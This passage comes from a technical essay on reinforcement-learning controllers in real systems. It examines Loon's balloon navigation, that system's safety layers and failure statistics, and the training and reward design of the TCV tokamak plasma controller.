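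Some accounts of Loon's work report a much larger improvement. AI Business gives an average TWR50 of 40.5% for StationSeeker and 55.1% for the learned controller, a difference of 3.5 hours a day, but it is unclear from the article whether these averages come from simulated or real flights. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions both simulation and the Pacific flights, then gives a figure for Loon of about 55% over flights of several days and sometimes weeks, which a reader could easily mistake for the Pacific result.

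The comparison between 40.5% and 55.1% is probably a simulation result. The difference is 14.6 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms, and neither figure matches a 7 percent gain. An average of 40.5% would also be strange for StationSeeker at a place where it was known to excel, but ordinary in a simulation benchmark that includes many places and seasons with poor winds. The same network averaged 31.8% in the open simulator, which shows how much the score depends on the winds in the test.

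The improvement in flight was therefore probably smaller than the figure most often quoted, and it was measured at one favourable site. It is still meaningful, because StationSeeker had been tuned for years and the learned controller kept balloons in range for more of the time while using less power.

### Two ways of staying near a target

Candido likens StationSeeker to the hare and Perciatelli44 to the tortoise. StationSeeker made for the target quickly, but often overshot it and had to turn back, tracing a figure of eight. Perciatelli44 approached the target less often and more slowly. While a balloon was in range, Perciatelli44 changed the balloon's altitude as little as possible, which left more energy for the larger manoeuvres needed once it drifted out.

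This behaviour fits the way StationSeeker favours winds blowing towards the target. It also fits Perciatelli44's reward, which was the same everywhere inside the circle and so gave the controller little to gain from flying to the centre.

Loon's balloons made manoeuvres that surprised its engineers long before the project used neural networks. *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* (Candido, 2019) describes the first time the older navigation system sent a balloon on a zigzag course. The engineers thought it was a mistake and overrode it by hand. When they later let a balloon complete such a course, it set a record time from Puerto Rico to Peru. In late 2017, four balloons stayed over empty ocean south of Puerto Rico. Candido looked for a configuration error until he saw in the forecasts that the winds were about to change and carry the balloons straight back.

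An odd flight path is therefore weak evidence that a controller has failed, whether engineers wrote it or trained it. With the older system, Candido could work out what the algorithm was doing by studying the forecasts. Engineers could study the same forecasts when a learned controller did something odd, but they had no written rule to compare with its action, which made it harder to tell during a flight whether the manoeuvre was clever or wrong.

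### Regular service and the end of Loon

After the Pacific test, Loon moved its learned controllers into normal operations. Candido writes that the change was unusually quick and smooth and improved performance on almost every measure. As far as Loon knew, this was the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system.

Loon began its first commercial service in 2020 with the operator Telkom Kenya. That December, Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* reported, citing Candido, that the learned controller was already flying balloons that served parts of Kenya. He said the next step was to try using it for the journey from launch sites such as Puerto Rico to the balloons' destinations. When the Kenyan service began, that journey often took more than a month. So at the end of 2020, other controllers apparently still flew balloons for much of their time in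 the air.

Alexander and colleagues report that Loon had started to extend the method, with test flights of prototypes that followed the long-range navigation maps, operated propellers for sideways movement, or coordinated several balloons. They expected all of Loon's future steering controllers to use reinforcement learning.

The company closed in 2021 before this could happen. Alexander and colleagues attribute the closure to business difficulties, writing that the road to commercial viability "proved much longer and riskier than hoped". Each balloon spent only a small part of its life above a service area with its telephone equipment switched on, and even then the equipment it could carry limited its revenue. Better steering could help with the first problem but not the second. Loon's engineers had concluded that a larger airship with propellers could make the service profitable, at an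 estimated five to ten times the cost of a balloon.

Learned controllers flew in production for an unknown period, probably between a few months and a year. They entered regular service after the Pacific test and no later than December 2020, and Loon still had a fleet serving Kenya in early 2021. There is also no known published count of the balloons or flight hours involved.

Most of Loon's total flight time is evidence about the balloons, the operating procedures and other controllers, rather than the learned controllers. The fleet had already passed one million hours by July 2019, when the first learned controller was beginning its first flight, and it finished with more than 1.9 million. For years, versions of the hand-designed Seeker algorithm flew almost all automated flights. Loon also kept its older search-based planners running in production while it developed Sleepwalk.

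### What 3,000 hours can show about rare failures

The Pacific test was long enough to compare average performance, because every hour of flight provides data on a balloon's time in range. The rate of rare failures is much harder to measure. Candido mentions no serious events during the test, but he does not state that none occurred, and no count is known.

Suppose there were none. If serious events happen independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is

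$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no serious events falls to 5%. Setting $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda = \ln(20)/T$, or about $3/T$. For 3,000 flight hours, the bound is about one serious event per 1,000 hours. If there had been one serious event, the bound would be about 4.7/3,000, or one per 630 hours.

In October 2020, Loon had close to 100 balloons aloft, which together flew about 2,400 hours a day. At one serious event per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have had more than two every day. The actual rate was probably far lower, but 3,000 hours without a serious event would not be enough to show it.

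Regular service could have supplied much stronger evidence. Twenty balloons flying under learned controllers for 90 days would accumulate 43,200 flight hours. If no serious event occurred in that time, the bound on the rate of such events would fall to about one per 14,400 hours. Loon may well have had such records internally.

Even these would fall far short of aviation standards. Alexander and colleagues write that an aviation safety case starts with a target level of safety, the highest acceptable likelihood of a catastrophic event or a death. For aircraft flying parallel routes, they cite a value of $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in about 67 million hours. Showing that a system meets this target from a clean record alone would take 200 million hours, or more than two centuries of flying by a fleet of 100 balloons. If all of Loon's 1.9 million hours had passed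 without a serious event, the upper bound on the rate of such events would still be about 100 times too high.

The comparison needs some care because the standard counts deaths and a balloon carries nobody. Alexander and colleagues argue that a rate per flight hour suits passenger aircraft better than uncrewed ones, where the danger is to people below and other air traffic. A balloon lost over the Pacific is much less likely to hurt anyone than one that comes down over a city, but each counts as one event.

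The assumptions behind the calculation were also doubtful in the Pacific test. About three balloons at a time flew in the same region for 39 days, so a storm or an unusual wind could have affected all of them at once. Candido identifies HBAL703's track as learned-controller flight path number 16 in Loon's published results, so the 3,000 hours apparently came from at least 16 stretches of flight, averaging eight days or less. If the risk depends mainly on the balloon's condition and the weather during each stretch, 16 stretches without a serious event show only that the chance of one is below about 17% per stretch. A failure that occurs only in another season or near large storms might not appear in the record.

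The flight hours also come from only one version of the software, Perciatelli44. The controllers that Loon put into regular service had extra tasks, so Perciatelli44's record is evidence about them only to the extent that they behaved the same way. Flight engineers also watched the fleet around the clock, and protective software limited what the network could do, so a clean record would be evidence about the network, the engineers and the protective software combined.

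Any argument that the flights were safe therefore has to depend largely on what happened after a bad command or a fault. If serious events occurred once per 1,000 hours, meeting the aviation target would require that at most about one in 67,000 of them killed anyone.

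## The safety layers around Loon's controller

Loon's public account of its learned controller describes the safeguards around it in one sentence. Candido writes that Loon wrapped the network in an "appropriate safety assurance layer" so that it would always steer safely. He doesn't explain which commands the layer rejected, what it sent to the balloon instead, or how often it intervened. He also doesn't say whether the balloons over Peru, the balloons over the Pacific and the fleet in regular service all used the same layer.

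Loon disclosed far more about its other protections. The network was one of many programs in Loon's data centres, and its commands passed through other software and electronics before reaching the balloon's pump and valve. Alexander and colleagues explain how these systems handled batteries, closed airspace and storms, and how a balloon could land itself after losing contact with the ground. Candido's layer may have been part of these protections or a separate program.

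The open simulator, the Balloon Learning Environment, has safety layers for battery, altitude and pressure, though Loon's production code may have differed. In simulator tests by Pasetsky and colleagues, Perciatelli44 repeatedly triggered the battery rule.

A policy trained with such a layer can depend on it. If the simulator blocks descent when a balloon's battery is low, the battery never runs out during training. Unless the reward penalises blocked descents, training does not teach the policy to stay well clear of the limit. Perciatelli44's reward did encourage safe use of power, but that did not keep the controller away from the limit in the open simulator. Any safety argument would therefore have to cover the network and the layer together, because the network's good record might not hold without the layer.

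### Pressure and battery limits

Sending a command from the data centre by satellite and receiving the balloon's reply typically took one to three minutes. That is too slow for responding to a sudden loss of altitude. Alexander and colleagues report that computers on the balloon therefore handled fast reactions, with the data centre as a backup. The onboard computers also operated the pump and valve to carry out altitude commands.

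The safety layers also kept the balloon from over-pressurising, because pumping in air to descend could put the skin at risk of bursting. Loon lists pressure protection among the functions that kept working when a balloon lost contact with the ground, and it presumably also worked while the link was up. If so, a network that kept ordering descents would have hit a limit it could not change. The protection needed accurate pressure readings, and Loon built and calibrated its own sensors because it found few on the market suitable for those altitudes.

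An empty battery was among the most serious failures a balloon could have, because the satellite radios would go dead and Loon could not control or even monitor the balloon. Loon therefore ranked everything that used power. The core avionics, the satellite radios and the system for ending a flight came first, along with the heaters they needed. Steering away from no-fly zones and heaters for the other electronics came next. Telephone service and ordinary steering came last.

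To protect the essential equipment, the software set a minimum battery charge that changed through the night. In its simplest form, the minimum at time $t$ is

$$E_{\min}(t) = P_c\,(t_s - t)$$

where $P_c$ is the power that the essential equipment draws and $t_s$ is the time when the solar panels start generating again. Suppose the essential equipment draws 60 watts and the panels will start in ten hours. The battery must then hold 600 watt-hours. Five hours later, 300 are enough. A balloon that starts the night with 700 watt-hours can spend 100 on steering and telephone service before the software cuts them off. Loon compared several versions of this curve, which left different amounts of power for those two uses.

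Fleet software on the ground set the minimum energy reserve, and the onboard computers enforced it. The network could waste energy above that minimum but should not have been able to draw on the reserve.

Wasting the spare energy could still leave the balloon unable to descend before dawn, as Greaves and Castro observed in the open simulator. If a wind then started to carry a real balloon towards closed airspace, and the only good wind was below it, any controller that took over would also lack the energy to descend. Loon ranked steering away from no-fly zones above telephone service, but the ranking would help only if enough energy remained.

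### Losing contact with the ground

Each balloon could communicate through two independent satellite networks, Iridium and Inmarsat. It could also use Loon's high-speed radio network when connected to it. Loon digitally signed its commands so that an attacker could not forge them or replay old ones.

If all of these channels failed, the balloon no longer received decisions from the learned controller. The onboard computers moved it to the last altitude they had received and held it there. They continued to enforce the pressure limit and the last battery minimum, but the balloon drifted with the wind at that altitude.

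A timer made the balloon end its own flight if neither satellite network had accepted a message from it for a set time. Loon found that three hours worked best, because that gave a network fault time to clear but was usually too short for the balloon to drift somewhere unfavourable. In a steady wind of 10 metres per second, the balloon would travel 108 kilometres in that time.

The timer was an interlock because it worked without the network or the data centre, but it responded only to the loss of the radio link. Alexander and colleagues note that a message counted as soon as a satellite accepted it, even if it never reached Loon. A fault in the data centre alone would therefore not have set off the timer. This prevented one failure on the ground from automatically bringing down every balloon three hours later. Harmful commands from the network would not have set off the timer either, as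 long as the link was working.

The balloon also carried a map of populated and sensitive areas where it should not come down. The map blocked termination while the balloon was above one of these areas, and the onboard software could steer it away from dense population centres before ending the flight. The map reduced the danger to people below but could leave an uncontrolled balloon in the air for longer.

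Losing electrical power had a more abrupt effect. Loon armed some of the termination charges before launch, and these fired about a minute after their circuit board lost power, using energy stored in capacitors. Loon chose to risk an unnecessary landing rather than leave an uncontrollable balloon in the air. A policy that completely drained the battery could have caused an unplanned landing, so the battery minimum was one of the most important limits on the network. It is unclear whether the map could still block termination after the board had lost power.

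Loon later moved the Inmarsat radio to the top of the balloon, close to the termination system, and gave it a backup battery. If the long cable from the equipment below failed, flight engineers could still choose a landing site along the balloon's path and arrange the descent with air traffic control.

### Bringing a balloon down

To end a flight, small explosive charges released spring-loaded blades, which cut holes in a film window at the top of the balloon. The helium escaped and the balloon sank. Loon fitted two of these rotary cutters, one as a backup, and a third cutter that let the gas out more slowly for a gentle landing. Flight engineers could fire the cutters remotely, which let them end a flight without going through the learned controller.

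Ending the flight removes the danger of an uncontrolled balloon but endangers aircraft and people below. From 2019, Loon introduced a system in which the balloon and the equipment hanging beneath it separated during the descent and landed under their own parachutes. In a planned landing, they separated about 3,000 metres above the ground, below the routes of commercial aircraft, so air traffic controllers had only one descending object to deal with in the upper airspace.

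An unexpected descent was harder to manage. Unless engineers had changed the settings, the balloon and its equipment separated at 10,600 metres, or earlier if the pressure changed fast enough to suggest a burst. This kept a collapsing balloon from tangling with the equipment, but it put two objects into airspace that airliners use.

Before a planned landing, software predicted where each part would come down by combining the expected rate of descent with the forecast wind at each height. Alexander and colleagues report that Loon tracked the error that 99% of landings should not exceed, which they call a key metric in "the operational safety case".

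The error is roughly proportional to how long the descent takes. If the forecast is wrong by 3 metres per second in the same direction throughout a 40-minute descent, the landing point shifts by about 7 kilometres. Loon tested a faster descent method that melted a larger opening in the balloon, and its predictions became many times more accurate. However, the empty balloon could then catch up with the equipment and tangle with it. Loon tried several devices to prevent this but struggled to make them reliable enough.

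The termination system could work regardless of what the network commanded. But the network's earlier choices of wind helped determine where the balloon was, and therefore what lay below it, when the system fired.

### Closed airspace

A typical Loon balloon flew over fifteen countries and crossed borders more than 200 times. Some countries had not given Loon general permission to fly over them, and others closed areas for military or other reasons. Loon used several layers of software to keep balloons out of these places, but no layer could guarantee success.

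The long-range maps discouraged routes through no-fly zones. Each map gave the estimated number of days to the target from every point on the globe. The program that made the maps worked backwards from the target and began by giving every point inside a no-fly zone a value of 100 days. High values then spread to nearby points from which the wind might carry a balloon into the zone, so controllers following the map tended to avoid those points too.

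For example, a direct route might take 10 days but carry a 5% chance of ending in a no-fly zone, which counts as 100 days. If the map averages the two outcomes, the route counts as 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100, or 14.5 days. A safer route of 13 days would be better, but if the only safer route takes 20 days, the balloon will take the direct one despite the risk.

Near the target, Loon relied partly on the steering controller to avoid closed airspace. This was also true of the learned controllers in regular service, so a fault in the network could have weakened the protection.

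Oracle, a program outside the controller, forecast each balloon's possible paths and estimated how likely it was to enter a no-fly zone. If the risk was too high, the dispatch software moved the balloon from its normal controller to one called AwayNoFly. Alexander and colleagues explain that this controller followed a map designed only to lead balloons away from every no-fly zone. It steered towards a place where the chance of entering a zone after 12 hours was below 10%. Once the balloon was safe enough for its usual dispatch program to handle, that program took over again.

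AwayNoFly was a fallback controller. It was probably hand-designed, since Loon's learned controllers for following long-range maps were still prototypes. If so, mistakes the network learned in training would not have carried over when AwayNoFly replaced it.

The check and the network were not fully independent, though, because Oracle and the training simulator used the same wind noise. If that noise left out a kind of wind found in the stratosphere, the network might steer badly in that wind while Oracle underestimated the danger.

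A 10% chance is also considerable for a large fleet. If 20 balloons each faced that risk, about two would enter a no-fly zone without further intervention. Oracle kept updating its estimates, and a balloon could return to AwayNoFly if its risk increased. This repeated checking probably prevented many incursions, but it could not help when every reachable wind blew towards the zone.

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that Loon could not guarantee that balloons would stay out of no-fly zones, because wind forecasts were poor. They call its record of avoiding these zones excellent but do not give the number of incursions there, so readers cannot tell how much the learned controllers changed the risk.

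### Storms below the balloon

Loon's balloons flew above most weather, but a large thunderstorm could still damage them through turbulence and electrical activity. The engineers worried more about the rapidly changing electric fields from nearby lightning than about direct strikes. The roughly 20-metre cable running up the balloon acted as an antenna, and the equipment at the top was the most exposed, including the termination system that Loon relied on to land a damaged balloon.

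Loon protected the electronics against these currents and also tried to keep balloons high above storms. Every 15 minutes, it received new estimates of storm activity and cloud height. If the index of storm activity reached 2.5 anywhere within 100 kilometres, the minimum safe altitude was at least 60,000 feet. The balloon also had to stay at least 5,000 feet above the highest cloud top within that distance.

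Suppose a balloon is flying at 54,000 feet, about 16.5 kilometres, when a storm with an index of 3 forms 80 kilometres away. The index sets a minimum altitude of 60,000 feet. The balloon must also stay at least 5,000 feet above the highest cloud, which reaches 57,000 feet, so that minimum is 62,000 feet. The higher minimum applies, and the balloon must climb to 62,000 feet.

The balloon in this example has to climb about 2.4 kilometres. A balloon usually takes 2 to 4 hours to cross its altitude range of about 4 kilometres, so this climb takes 1.2 to 2.4 hours. The balloon can then use only the top kilometre or so of its range until the storm passes, which leaves fewer winds to choose from. It may have to drift away from its target to stay safe.

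Storms can form directly below a balloon and grow faster than it can climb. Flight engineers could remotely drop powdered ballast to speed up the ascent, but the balloon might still spend some time below the safe altitude. A low battery would not prevent the climb, because rising needs no pumping.

Loon treated storms as temporary no-fly zones with an altitude limit. Alexander and colleagues report that this let the company reuse its airspace-avoidance software for both its hand-designed and its learned controllers. They do not make clear whether the software overrode the network or only supplied limits for it to follow. If the software overrode the network, the command to climb did not depend on what the network had learned; otherwise, the protection depended partly on the network. Either way, the rule reduced the risk of storm damage but did not eliminate it.

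### What the flight engineers could do

Loon used software to monitor its fleet instead of assigning a pilot to each balloon. The software raised an exception when something left its normal range, for example when a balloon's battery or helium ran low or its flight path led towards restricted airspace. It gave each exception a priority and alerted the engineers on duty. Whoever accepted an exception was responsible for resolving it.

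Each balloon sent thousands of data points every minute or even every few seconds. Loon believed that people are poor at finding rare problems in so much data and that software should do the monitoring. This freed engineers to deal with the problems the software found, but it also made them depend on its detection rules. The software might not have flagged a network that steered strangely while the battery, altitude and expected path all looked normal.

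Alexander and colleagues describe three levels at which engineers could intervene. Engineers could send a balloon an individual command, such as moving to a particular altitude. They could assign it a different steering controller, or change the dispatch program that assigned tasks and controllers across the fleet. Loon encouraged engineers to work at the highest level possible and let the automation handle the details.

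Being able to change controllers was particularly useful with a learned system. If an engineer distrusted the network, switching to one of Loon's older controllers would have been safer than trying to repair the network during a flight. The balloons moved slowly, so engineers also had time to investigate, although a fast-growing storm could leave them less than an hour.

Loon had a chain of command, headed by the operations director, for decisions that affected a whole region or the fleet. Loon could page off-duty engineers when the workload suddenly increased, and they could help from anywhere with a good internet connection. It also had an emergency response plan and held drills.

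Loon tracked when, why and how engineers overrode its automation. Such records could show how often engineers overrode the learned controllers, and whether they did so for safety or to improve service. No published figures for the learned controllers are known, apart from Candido's statement that the Peru test needed no human intervention.

### Faults that could affect the whole fleet

Like the learned controller, the programs that managed the batteries, airspace and dispatching could make dangerous mistakes. They ran on the same data-centre infrastructure as the network. Loon spread them across three data centres, so losing one would not necessarily stop them, but a software error could still affect all three.

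Alexander and colleagues describe the control software as a single failure domain for the whole fleet and write that Loon would clearly have needed to divide it. The need was greatest for changes that reached every balloon at once. Loon could change some settings without first trying them on a small part of the fleet. Alexander and colleagues call this "a ticking time bomb", though it never caused the disaster they feared.

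The onboard computers enforced limits such as a minimum battery charge, which the network could not lower but the fleet software could. If the fleet software had sent every balloon too low a minimum, the onboard computers would have enforced it, and layers that protected against a bad policy would have failed together.

Loon tried to limit such errors with code reviews, automated tests and tests on real equipment at stratospheric temperatures. It preferred to update its data-centre software in small, frequent steps because engineers could find and undo a faulty change more easily. It never updated the onboard flight software after launch, although it could have done so to fix a dangerous enough fault. A bad data-centre release therefore could not change the code that held altitude or controlled the termination system.

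Loon also separated the telephone equipment from the safety-critical electronics with a software firewall. Faulty updates permanently disabled the telephone equipment on two of the hundreds of balloons that flew, but Loon could still control and monitor both balloons, and they later landed safely. These failures are direct evidence that the separation worked, but they do not show what would happen if the learned controller sent harmful steering commands.

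### Aviation rules and Loon's safety record

Existing aviation rules did not fit a large fleet of automated balloons. According to Alexander and colleagues, most balloon regulations, including those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, did not require any supervision in flight. Loon supervised its balloons around the clock. It also needed specific permission and a written agreement in each country it wanted to launch from, fly over or land in.

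To get this permission, Loon adopted a safety management system based on ICAO guidance. Such a system sets out how an organisation identifies hazards, controls risks and learns from failures. Loon also fitted certified transponders, which let air traffic controllers and other aircraft track the balloons. Alexander and colleagues write that certification was necessary for Loon's safety cases for flying over many countries.

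These safety cases are not known to be public, and it is unclear whether any of them discussed the learned controller. They could have relied mainly on protections that did not change with the controller, such as the transponder, the termination system and the landing procedures. This might help explain how Loon moved its networks into regular service so quickly. If a safety case already assumed that a balloon could drift off course under any controller, it would have needed fewer changes for a new steering policy.

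Landing data would help to test such a case. Loon analysed every landing that missed its target or could have gone better. The causes included faulty equipment, wind that dragged the balloon along the ground and inaccurate information about conditions at the landing site. None of these necessarily involved the steering controller, so a count of bad landings would provide little evidence about whether the network was safe.

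Alexander and colleagues call Loon's overall safety record exceptional, but their chapters on software and aviation safety give no count of unplanned landings or other serious incidents. The date of each incident would matter, because Loon had not flown a learned controller before July 2019. For later incidents, it would also matter which controller was steering, since the fleet continued to use several kinds.

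## How the TCV controller was trained and its limits encoded

Loon's network chose an action every few minutes, which usually left other software time to correct a mistake. On TCV, the policy set 19 coil voltages 10,000 times a second, and an elongated plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues built many of the machine's limits into training so that each policy would learn to stay away from them before it controlled a real plasma. They trained a separate policy for each kind of experiment, using targets that specified the plasma's shape, position and current at every moment.

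### The simulator

The policies learned in FGE (Forward Grad-Shafranov Evolution), a program from the Swiss Plasma Center that calculates how a plasma responds to changing coil voltages. FGE treats each coil, and each of the filaments that represent the vessel wall, as an electrical circuit. In its usual form, the equation for circuit $i$ is

$$V_i = R_i I_i + \frac{d}{dt}\Big(\sum_j M_{ij} I_j + \Phi_i\Big)$$

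Here $V_i$ is the voltage from the power supply (zero for the vessel wall), $R_i$ the resistance and $I_i$ the current. $M_{ij}$ measures how strongly a changing current in circuit $j$ induces a voltage in circuit $i$, and $\Phi_i$ is the magnetic flux through circuit $i$ due to the plasma. The model must include the wall because a moving plasma induces currents in it, and these currents briefly slow the plasma down.

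For the plasma itself, FGE assumes that magnetic force and pressure always balance, or $\mathbf{J} \times \mathbf{B} = \nabla p$, where $\mathbf{J}$ is the current density, $\mathbf{B}$ the magnetic field and $p$ the pressure. If the plasma is the same all the way round the doughnut, this becomes the Grad–Shafranov equation:

$$\Delta^*\psi = -\mu_0 R^2 \frac{dp}{d\psi} - F\frac{dF}{d\psi}$$

The unknown is the magnetic flux $\psi$ at each point of the vessel's cross-section. $\Delta^*$ is a combination of second derivatives, $R$ is the distance from the machine's central axis, $\mu_0$ is a physical constant, and $F$ is $R$ times the magnetic field that runs the long way around the ring-shaped vessel. Lines of constant $\psi$ form nested loops, and the outermost closed loop is the edge of the plasma, so solving the equation gives the plasma's shape.

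A single "lumped" equation describes the total plasma current $I_p$, as though the plasma were one loop of wire. In simplified form it is

$$L_p \frac{dI_p}{dt} + R_p I_p = V_{\text{ind}}$$

where $L_p$ and $R_p$ are the plasma's inductance and resistance, and $V_{\text{ind}}$ is the voltage that the coils induce in it. Keeping the current steady takes a constant voltage of $R_p I_p$, and the transformer coils can induce one only while their own current keeps changing. If the real plasma has 10% more resistance than the simulated one, the current in those coils has to change about 10% faster, and it reaches its limit sooner.

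FGE describes the pressure and current inside the plasma with simple polynomial curves instead of modelling how heat and current spread through it. The curves depend on the total current and two numbers that the designers choose. One is the normalised pressure $\beta_p$, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to magnetic pressure. The other, $q_A$, describes how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. Both change in a real plasma as heaters switch on and the plasma changes shape, but FGE keeps them at the values the designers chose.

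The simulated plasma therefore cannot suddenly lose its heat, as a real one does in the thermal quench of a disruption, or develop a disturbance that is stronger on one side of the doughnut. Felici (2022) adds in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the model leaves out magnetic iron and the currents that flow just outside the plasma's edge.

Degrave and colleagues accepted these omissions because the magnetic equations describe what the coils can control, and because a fuller model would have been too slow. Even FGE is slow by the standards of reinforcement learning. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a typical training step takes about two seconds to compute, so simulating one second of plasma, or 10,000 steps, takes around five hours. Part of the delay arises because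 a policy that tries random voltages pushes the plasma into barely plausible states, where the equations are harder to solve.

### Preparing for differences from the real machine

A policy trained on perfect readings and instant power supplies might fail on TCV, where signals are delayed and noisy. Degrave and colleagues measured the sensors' delay and noise during a steady period of a real experiment and added both to the simulated readings. They gave the simulated power supplies a fixed delay and a fixed voltage error, also taken from data, and a second error that varied randomly between runs.

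At the start of each run, the program drew new values for the plasma's resistance, its normalised pressure and the concentration of its current, then held them constant until the run ended. Each value came from a log-uniform distribution, which makes a value between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 4. The ranges were taken from earlier TCV experiments.

No sensor on TCV measures these values directly, so the policy never received them and had to learn voltages that worked across all the combinations. The values were drawn independently, but in a real plasma they are related. A hotter plasma, for example, has a higher pressure and a lower resistance, so some simulated combinations may never occur on TCV. Training on them may reduce accuracy slightly, but it also leaves fewer conditions that the policy was not trained on.

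Holding the values constant during a run is a larger simplification, because heating can change a real plasma's pressure within a fraction of a second. The policy learned to handle both low and high pressure, but only in separate runs. A plasma outside the ranges altogether is a more serious problem, and is most likely in a new kind of experiment with little past data. For one such experiment, with two separate plasmas in the vessel, the team treated the plasmas as having no pressure and varied their conductivity and the starting currents in the transformer coils.

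The controller was transferred to TCV zero-shot, with no training on the real machine, but it did not work at the first attempt. Degrave and colleagues later said deployment had "mostly just worked", though they also reported that they had to revise the reward several times to get a stable plasma and upgrade the simulator before a policy succeeded. Experience with the real machine therefore shaped the controller indirectly, through the engineers' revisions.

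### How the policy learned

At each step the policy receives 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field, 19 of coil currents and one of the difference in current between the two transformer circuits. It also receives the targets for that step, including 32 points along the desired edge of the plasma. It outputs a voltage command for each of the 19 coils. The policy has to extract any information it needs about the plasma's shape from the raw measurements, because it doesn't reconstruct the shape as a separate calculation.

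The learning algorithm was maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in a given situation. MPO improves the policy by taking a recorded situation, drawing several possible sets of voltages from the current policy, and giving each a weight proportional to

$$e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the best estimates. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a set of voltages with an estimate 0.1 higher gets 2.7 times the weight. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the heavily weighted voltages more likely, but limits how far the policy can change in one update. The limit matters because the critic's early estimates are poor, and a policy that followed them all the way could become much worse.

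During training, the policy outputs a mean and a spread for each coil, and the voltage is drawn at random from the bell curve they define. This randomness lets the algorithm explore. On the tokamak, the policy uses only the mean, so the same inputs always produce the same voltages.

Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 simulators in parallel. Each started from a plasma state reconstructed from an earlier TCV experiment at the moment of handover. A run usually simulated one second unless it ended early. The results went into a memory of recent runs, and a single learning program drew random samples from it. Training generally took one to three days.

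At the speed Tracey and colleagues report, 5,000 simulators would complete about 24,000 one-second runs in a day. TCV needs about 15 minutes between experiments, so it would take 250 days of continuous operation to complete as many. Three days of training would produce only 20 hours of simulated plasma, compared with the millions of flight hours that Loon used. But at 10,000 decisions a second, those 20 hours contain about 720 million decisions, while ten million hours of balloon flight, at one decision every three minutes, contain 200 million.

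The critic was deliberately given more parameters than the policy (718,337 against 266,280) and a memory, which the policy lacked. The critic's recurrent layer carried information from one step to the next, so it could use recent readings to infer what it could not tell from a single set, such as how fast the plasma was moving or the effect of a delayed command. When Degrave and colleagues replaced it with a critic that had no memory, training went notably worse, even when the replacement had more than three million parameters.

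Felici says the critic had access to the simulator's entire state, but the journal article describes the critic as inferring the state from measurements and leaves the use of extra information to future work.

The policy had to be small because TCV's control loop repeats every 100 microseconds and spends half of that on signal processing and logging, which left the network 50 microseconds to calculate all 19 voltages. Degrave and colleagues removed the parts used only for exploration, compiled the rest into fast machine code and tested its timing extensively before running each policy on TCV. They describe the result as guaranteed to run within the time available, though this guarantee covers only the timing of the voltages, not their values.

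The discount factor was 0.99 per step, which gives a short planning horizon at this control rate. A reward 10 milliseconds away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 50 milliseconds away for less than 1%. This horizon is long enough to control a vertical displacement that grows 2.7-fold every millisecond. But if a coil current drifts towards its limit over a tenth of a second, the penalty at the end has almost no effect on the value of the first decisions. The designers can discourage this drift earlier by including the coil currents in the reward.

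### Turning goals and limits into one number

Felici lists more than fifteen possible parts of the reward, including the plasma's current and position, the distance between its edge and the target points, the currents in several coils, and a penalty for voltages outside the permitted range. For each part, the error is the difference between what the designers wanted and what the simulator produced, and a formula converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

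One version, which Tracey and colleagues set out in detail, uses two reference errors. An error of $e_{\text{good}}$ or less scores 1, and an error of $e_{\text{bad}}$ scores 0.1. Arranged to give those values, the formula is

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{\,u}}\right), \qquad u = \frac{e - e_{\text{good}}}{e_{\text{bad}} - e_{\text{good}}}$$

A second formula combines the scores into a total:

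$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i\, e^{\alpha s_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha s_i}}$$

The weights $w_i$ set the importance of each goal. When $\alpha$ is zero, the total is an ordinary weighted average. A negative $\alpha$ gives low scores extra influence, and a strongly negative one brings the total close to the worst score.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the reference errors for the plasma's shape, which are 0.5 and 5 centimetres as in the original work. If the edge of the plasma is 2 centimetres from its target, $u$ is one third and the shape scores 0.55. If the plasma current scores 0.9 and the balance between the transformer coils scores 1, the total with equal weights and $\alpha = -5$ is 0.63, well below the plain average of 0.82.

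If the policy halves the shape error to 1 centimetre, the shape score rises to 0.84 and the total to 0.89. Perfecting the plasma current instead would slightly lower the total, from 0.635 to 0.628, because the formula gives a higher score less weight. Training therefore concentrates on the goal that the policy is meeting worst.

Limits were instead encoded as termination conditions, which stop a simulated run and give the policy a large negative reward. Degrave and colleagues used them for the maximum coil current and for the edge safety factor, which is the number of times a magnetic field line at the plasma's edge travels the long way round the doughnut for each turn the short way. If this number is too low, the plasma is prone to disruption. Felici also lists a plasma too far from its target and a simulator that fails to find a solution. FGE checked for terminations 50,000 times a second,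 five times for each decision by the policy, so it could detect a limit crossed briefly between decisions.

To weigh the penalty against the rest of the reward, suppose the policy can reach the 1-centimetre error only by running one coil close to its current limit. Degrave and colleagues scaled the reward so that perfect control earned 100 per second, or 0.01 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return from a steady reward equals its value before scaling, so running the coil near its limit returns 0.89, which is 0.26 more than the 0.63 from the cautious option.

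Suppose the penalty for crossing the limit is 100, again an invented figure, and any crossing would come almost at once. If the manoeuvre crosses the limit in 1% of simulated runs, the average penalty is 1, and training favours caution. If it crosses in 0.1% of runs, the average penalty is only 0.1, and training favours the bolder policy. A larger penalty lowers the crossing probability below which training favours the bolder policy, but no finite penalty brings that probability to zero.

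### Poor models and stuck coils

Degrave and colleagues also used rewards and terminations to keep the policy away from conditions that FGE represents badly, a technique they call learned-region avoidance. Without it, a policy might earn high rewards for a plasma that exists only because the simulator is wrong. The method works only for weaknesses that the designers know about. A failed calculation is easy to detect, but a plausible wrong answer would not end the run.

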